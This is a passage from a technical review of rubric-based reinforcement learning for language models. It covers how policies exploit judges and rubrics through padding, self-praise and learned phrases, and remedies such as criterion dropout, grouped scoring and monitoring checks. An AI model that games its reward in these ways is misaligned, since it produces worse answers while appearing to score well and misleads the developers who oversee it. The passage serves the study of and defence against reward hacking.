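The first term is negative for a feature that occurs mostly in bad responses, so the feature spreads more slowly. The second term is small for a rare feature. With $\alpha=0.5$, it is 0.005 at $p=1\%$ and 0.125 at $p=50\%$. A shortcut can therefore go almost unnoticed for hundreds of steps and then spread quickly. In five of the six runs, its use rose by at least 40 percentage points within 100 steps of the onset. The exception was the fixed format. The policy could produce it only 66% of the time when asked to, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

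The damage on HealthBench varied with the behaviour the policy learned. The untrained policy scored 42.8, and a policy trained on the clean reward scored 47.4. Rewarding self-praise lowered the score to 36.1, but the policies that learned to use blessings or particular words still beat the untrained one, at 43.2 and 44.4 respectively. A general chat test can fail to show any of the harm. The self-praising policy from VerInstruct fell from 31.7 to 23.7 on an instruction-following test, while its Arena-Hard score barely changed, from 10.3 to 10.5.

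### Dropping criteria at random

Using a stronger judge for every training response is expensive. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to make a cheap judge harder to exploit. They trained Qwen3 policies of three sizes on RubricHub prompts, using GPT-4o-mini to supply the reward. Every 20 steps, the medical policies answered HealthBench-Hard, a separate set of 1,000 difficult prompts, and the science policies answered 368 ResearchQA prompts that were absent from training. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, both graded these responses.

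With ordinary training, the 8-billion-parameter medical policy's reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined. GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses rose to 72%, and the gap between the judges grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the reference score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. By then, every response from the science policy reached the length limit, so truncation may explain some of the fall.

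The remedy is to remove a randomly chosen share $f$ of the criteria from the reward at each step. GRPO compares the responses to a prompt with one another, so they are all scored on the same remaining criteria. Testing still uses the full rubric.

Suppose one response leads its group by a full point on a single criterion, and another leads by a tenth of a point on each of ten. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both have an expected lead of half a point, but the standard deviation of the lead is 0.5 for the first response and 0.16 for the second. Dropout makes the reward for exploiting a single criterion less reliable without lowering its average. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition rather than a proven explanation.

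The table gives reference scores. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600.

| Policy | Ordinary training, peak | Ordinary training, late | 30% dropped, late | 50% dropped, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, 8B | 31.2 | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Medical, 4B | 27.9 | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Medical, 1.7B | 19.8 | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| Science, 8B | 67.5 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, 4B | 63.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
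| Science, 1.7B | 50.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it, and the peaks were similar with and without it. In all six cases, stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given a better policy than continuing with dropout. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't run frequent checks with a stronger judge.

The smaller medical gains are also uncertain. Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical policy twice with 50% dropout and got late scores of 26.2 and 23.1, the second no better than ordinary training. The 3.1-point difference between these runs is larger than the best gain for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy, which had late scores of 28.7, 29.2, 28.5, 30.1 and 27.7 with 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% dropped. The main evidence for preferring 30–50% is therefore that these rates helped in several settings. The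 science gains of 6 to 7 points for the largest policy are more convincing, though they too come from single runs.

Dropping criteria at random works less well when some of them repeat one another. One medical rubric, for a question about the age at which small children usually get a certain elbow injury, has 16 criteria, and three of them concern how rare the injury becomes after age five. If each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three disappear together only one time in eight. If similar criteria are instead dropped as a block, all three disappear half of the time. Block dropping raised the late reference score in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from a comparison with the worse of the two ordinary-dropout runs just described, and it shrinks to less than one point when both runs of each kind are averaged.

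Yang and colleagues also tried POW3R, which gives more weight to criteria on which the responses in a group differ. It ended at 27.0, compared with 28.2 for ordinary training, possibly because it concentrates the reward on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit.

### When the rubric leaves something out

Training a policy to satisfy the rubric can also make its answers worse. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical policy trained with the strong judge to the untrained policy. The panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when it judged without it. On scales from 1 to 7, training raised completeness by 1.07 but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

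They trace this to what the criteria reward. A model sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts into those that reward including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, and those that forbid something or check whether statements are true.

| Type of criterion | Share of rubric weight (%) | Satisfied before training (%) | Satisfied after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Include something | 90.2 | 27.6 | 42.5 |
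| Be correct or avoid something | 8.6 | 51.6 | 49.6 |

The remaining weight was unclassified. By these figures, the first type of criterion raised the average score by about 13.4 points and the second lowered it by about 0.2. Even if the policy had failed every criterion of the second type, its score would have risen by about nine points.

The rubric about the elbow injury, also from RubricHub, illustrates the problem. The question needs a one-line answer, but the rubric rewards a section headed "Upper Age Limit", a numbered list of at least three anatomical factors and the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Two criteria reward a short, focused answer, but a policy can lose the points for both and still raise its total score by adding material.

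The evidence that responses got worse overall is limited in two ways. First, the judges without a rubric were still instructed to score conciseness and relevance, and to rate a list with several errors below a shorter accurate answer. These instructions count against long responses, although they are less likely to explain the loss of factual correctness. Second, nobody retrained the policy with a different balance of criteria, so the link between the type of criterion and the loss of quality is only a correlation from single training runs.

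Adding penalties, the obvious remedy, made no difference in an experiment by Gunjal and colleagues. Policies scored 37.2% on 1,000 HealthBench prompts whether or not the rubrics included criteria about faults to avoid. The researchers suspect that the model that wrote those criteria could not predict the faults that mattered. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to what a response includes, so its scores may not reflect the benefit of such penalties.

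### Criteria that must hold together

The first bicarbonate reply kept over two thirds of its marks despite recommending the wrong dose, because other criteria made up for it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) argues that this kind of compensation causes much of the damage, even when the criteria themselves are sound. Its remedy is ProRubric, which sorts a rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a task. A group earns its weight only if the response meets every criterion in it:

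$$\tilde R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k}q_i}{\sum_k W_k}.$$

Here $q_i$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $i$, $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$, and $W_k$ is their total weight. If the formula, dose and partial-correction criteria for the bicarbonate question formed one group, the wrong dose would cancel all 14 of their points, and the reply would score 2/16, or 0.13, instead of 0.69. Each group also has a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. In practice, a model rewrites each group as one description, and the judge gives one verdict per group.

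The study trained Qwen3 policies on RubricHub's medical prompts with Doubao-mini as the judge, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the results. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each prompt. Appropriateness is the score on its consensus criteria, which physicians wrote and which cover decisions such as whether an emergency referral is clear. These are averages over three runs of the 4-billion-parameter policy:

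| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The policy trained on the weighted sum answered the message "My baby has a fever" with a 10,900-character reply that failed both physician criteria. The ProRubric policy's reply was 5,300 characters long and met both. Halving the response limit barely helped on average, so length alone does not explain the worse performance.

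Changing only how the criteria were combined recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. But a single overall score, the method that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues, did as well as ProRubric here. ProRubric had a clearer advantage in science, recovering 7.5 points, while the versions with unchanged criteria recovered at most 3.2.

ProRubric's medical policy still scored 17 points below the untrained policy on appropriateness. Some of the remaining loss may come from the rubric's omissions, and some from the sum across groups, which still rewards extra material. Scorer error also contributes. Before the policy was trained on the weighted sum, a judge from Doubao-mini's family passed responses that DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed on about a quarter of the physician criteria. After training, this rose to nearly half.

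On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam that uses no rubric, training on the weighted sum lowered accuracy from 65.2% to 62.6%, while training with ProRubric left it at 65.1%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the weighted sum lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Scores on single benchmarks varied considerably between runs, so these results are weak evidence that rubric training harms medical knowledge.

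A developer can look for such incentives before training by editing responses and recording how the reward changes. On 300 clinical cases, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted sum by 7.3 points, while deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9. Recommending a needless and risky test raised it by only 0.3. The ProRubric reward rose by 2.2 points for the first edit, and fell by 2.2 for the second and 5.8 for the third. A harmless paraphrase changed each reward by about one point.

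The effect also depends on the domain. Training on the weighted sum lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. A single judge without a rubric is an unreliable check, because in science GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained policy in 90.3% of pairs and DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred it in 1.2%.

### Gains on tests without rubrics

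Rubric rewards have also improved policies on tests where a judge's preferences don't affect the score. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 science prompts and tested it on GPQA-Diamond, which consists of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Their best rubric reward raised accuracy by up to 7% in relative terms over a reward based on a direct rating without a rubric. At a baseline of 35%, that would be about 2.5 percentage points. They chose the training prompts to match GPQA-Diamond's subjects, so the result shows transfer to a new format more than to a new field.

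Their relative gain on HealthBench was larger, at up to 31%. But GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward and also graded that test, so some of the gain may come from the trained model learning what GPT-4o-mini scores highly.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, generated about 100,000 questions and rubrics from scientific and technical documents. The policy, Llama 3.1 8B, saw only the question. The judge, GPT-OSS-20B, also saw the source passage, so it could check facts as well as coverage. On held-out questions, the policy's score from this judge rose from 26.1% to 71.7%. Its accuracy also rose on four outside tests:

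| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 84.53 | 85.44 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 50.06 | 52.88 |
| GPQA Main | 25.22 | 33.93 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 24.24 | 32.32 |

The GSM8K gain is only 12 of 1,319 questions and could be due to chance. The GPQA gains are larger, but GPQA-Diamond is a subset of GPQA Main, so the two gains are not independent. The untrained policy scored about 25% on both, the score expected from guessing among four options. Training may have improved the policy's scientific reasoning, or it may have taught the policy to work through a question and give a usable answer. All four results come from a single run.

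### Why some runs transfer and others fail

Part of the difference lies in the tests. A multiple-choice exam doesn't measure padding or buried advice, so a policy can improve on it while its written answers get worse. In the science runs of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training the 4-billion-parameter policy on the weighted sum raised its GPQA-Diamond score from 41.1% to 44.7%, while appropriateness fell by 11.2 points. The successful studies did not rule out a similar loss. Bhattarai and colleagues had no second judge and note that their held-out scores cannot rule out that the policy exploited the judge it was trained against.

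The information given to the judge probably matters too. Bhattarai and colleagues gave their judge the source passage. Gunjal and colleagues found that policies trained with rubrics generated from reference answers scored 35.9% on HealthBench, compared with 32.0% for policies trained with rubrics generated without them. A rubric that includes the right answer gives the judge less opportunity to credit a plausible wrong one.

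The strength of the judge and the form of the reward are less complete explanations. Gunjal and colleagues got their GPQA gain with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the same model that Mahmoud and colleagues used as their weak judge. Bhattarai and colleagues used a weighted sum as the reward. So neither a weak judge nor a weighted sum prevents transfer to an exam, though either can make written answers worse. The amount of training may also matter, since Mahmoud and colleagues used a learning rate 14 times that of Bhattarai and colleagues, but no study varied this alone.

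### What to monitor and when to stop

The training reward cannot say when to stop. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it peaked at or just before the last checkpoint, even when the reference score had peaked long before. They propose a cheaper signal than a panel of judges, based on the policy's own probabilities. The policy first writes responses $y$ with the rubric in its prompt. The signal is then

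$$\Delta=\text{average of }\big[\ell_{\text{without}}(y)-\ell_{\text{with}}(y)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to the response, without or with the rubric in its prompt. $\Delta$ is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy learns to write by itself what it would write if it saw the rubric.

With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained policy scored 0.75 on medical prompts, higher than any trained policy scored without the rubric. Much of what a policy learns from rubric training may therefore be how to anticipate what the rubric contains.

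Within each run, $\Delta$ correlated with the reference score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of it. For three policy sizes under the weak medical judge, stopping at the peak of $\Delta$ lost at most 0.13% in reference score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the training reward. The difference is small, and $\Delta$ does not detect gaps in the rubric. Under the strong judge, $\Delta$ kept improving while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy.

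Reading the training logs can reveal shortcuts that no score measures. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late responses, proposes a shortcut and searches for the training step where it became common. Over the six runs with planted preferences, the best version's estimate of that step was off by an average of 20 steps. Monitors that judged responses step by step detected exploitation in only three of the six runs. All six runs contained exploitation, so this comparison doesn't measure false alarms.

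| What to track | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge from another model family, same rubric | Scorer error | Gaps in the rubric and errors that both judges share |
| Criteria from another source, or several judges without a rubric | Gaps in the rubric | Faults outside those criteria, or ones the judges tolerate |
| The policy's own probabilities | The point where a weak judge stops helping | Gaps in the rubric |
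| Response length, and early responses beside late ones | Padding, templates and self-praise | Errors of fact |

These checks need many prompts to detect a small decline. The weak judge's HealthBench decline was 1.5 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 25 points across prompts and a correlation of 0.7 between checkpoints, it takes about 650 prompts for a decline of that size to be two standard errors from zero. Cost limits how often a developer can check. A run with 64 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt grades 51,200 responses in 100 steps. If a stronger judge costs 20 times as much per response, using it to check 300 responses once during those steps adds about 12% to the grading cost, and doing so every 25 steps adds about 47%.

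The developer should run all the checks on the untrained policy and again early in training. In one set of medical runs trained on the weighted sum, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps. If scores on independent criteria fall that early, the developer should stop training and change the rubric or how its criteria are combined, because further training will probably make the decline worse.

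Scorer error can take longer to show, as it did in the medical run that peaked near step 240. A reasonable rule is to stop training when the reference score has not improved over several checks and to keep the checkpoint with the highest score. The developer should then measure that checkpoint on fresh prompts, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually an overestimate.

A rubric-trained scorer needs one more check during reinforcement learning, because the policy's responses may drift away from those the scorer was trained on. At each checkpoint, the person or model that graded the scorer's training responses can grade a small sample of new ones. If the scorer's agreement with those grades falls, the developer should pause the run, add newly graded responses to the training set and retrain the scorer before continuing.
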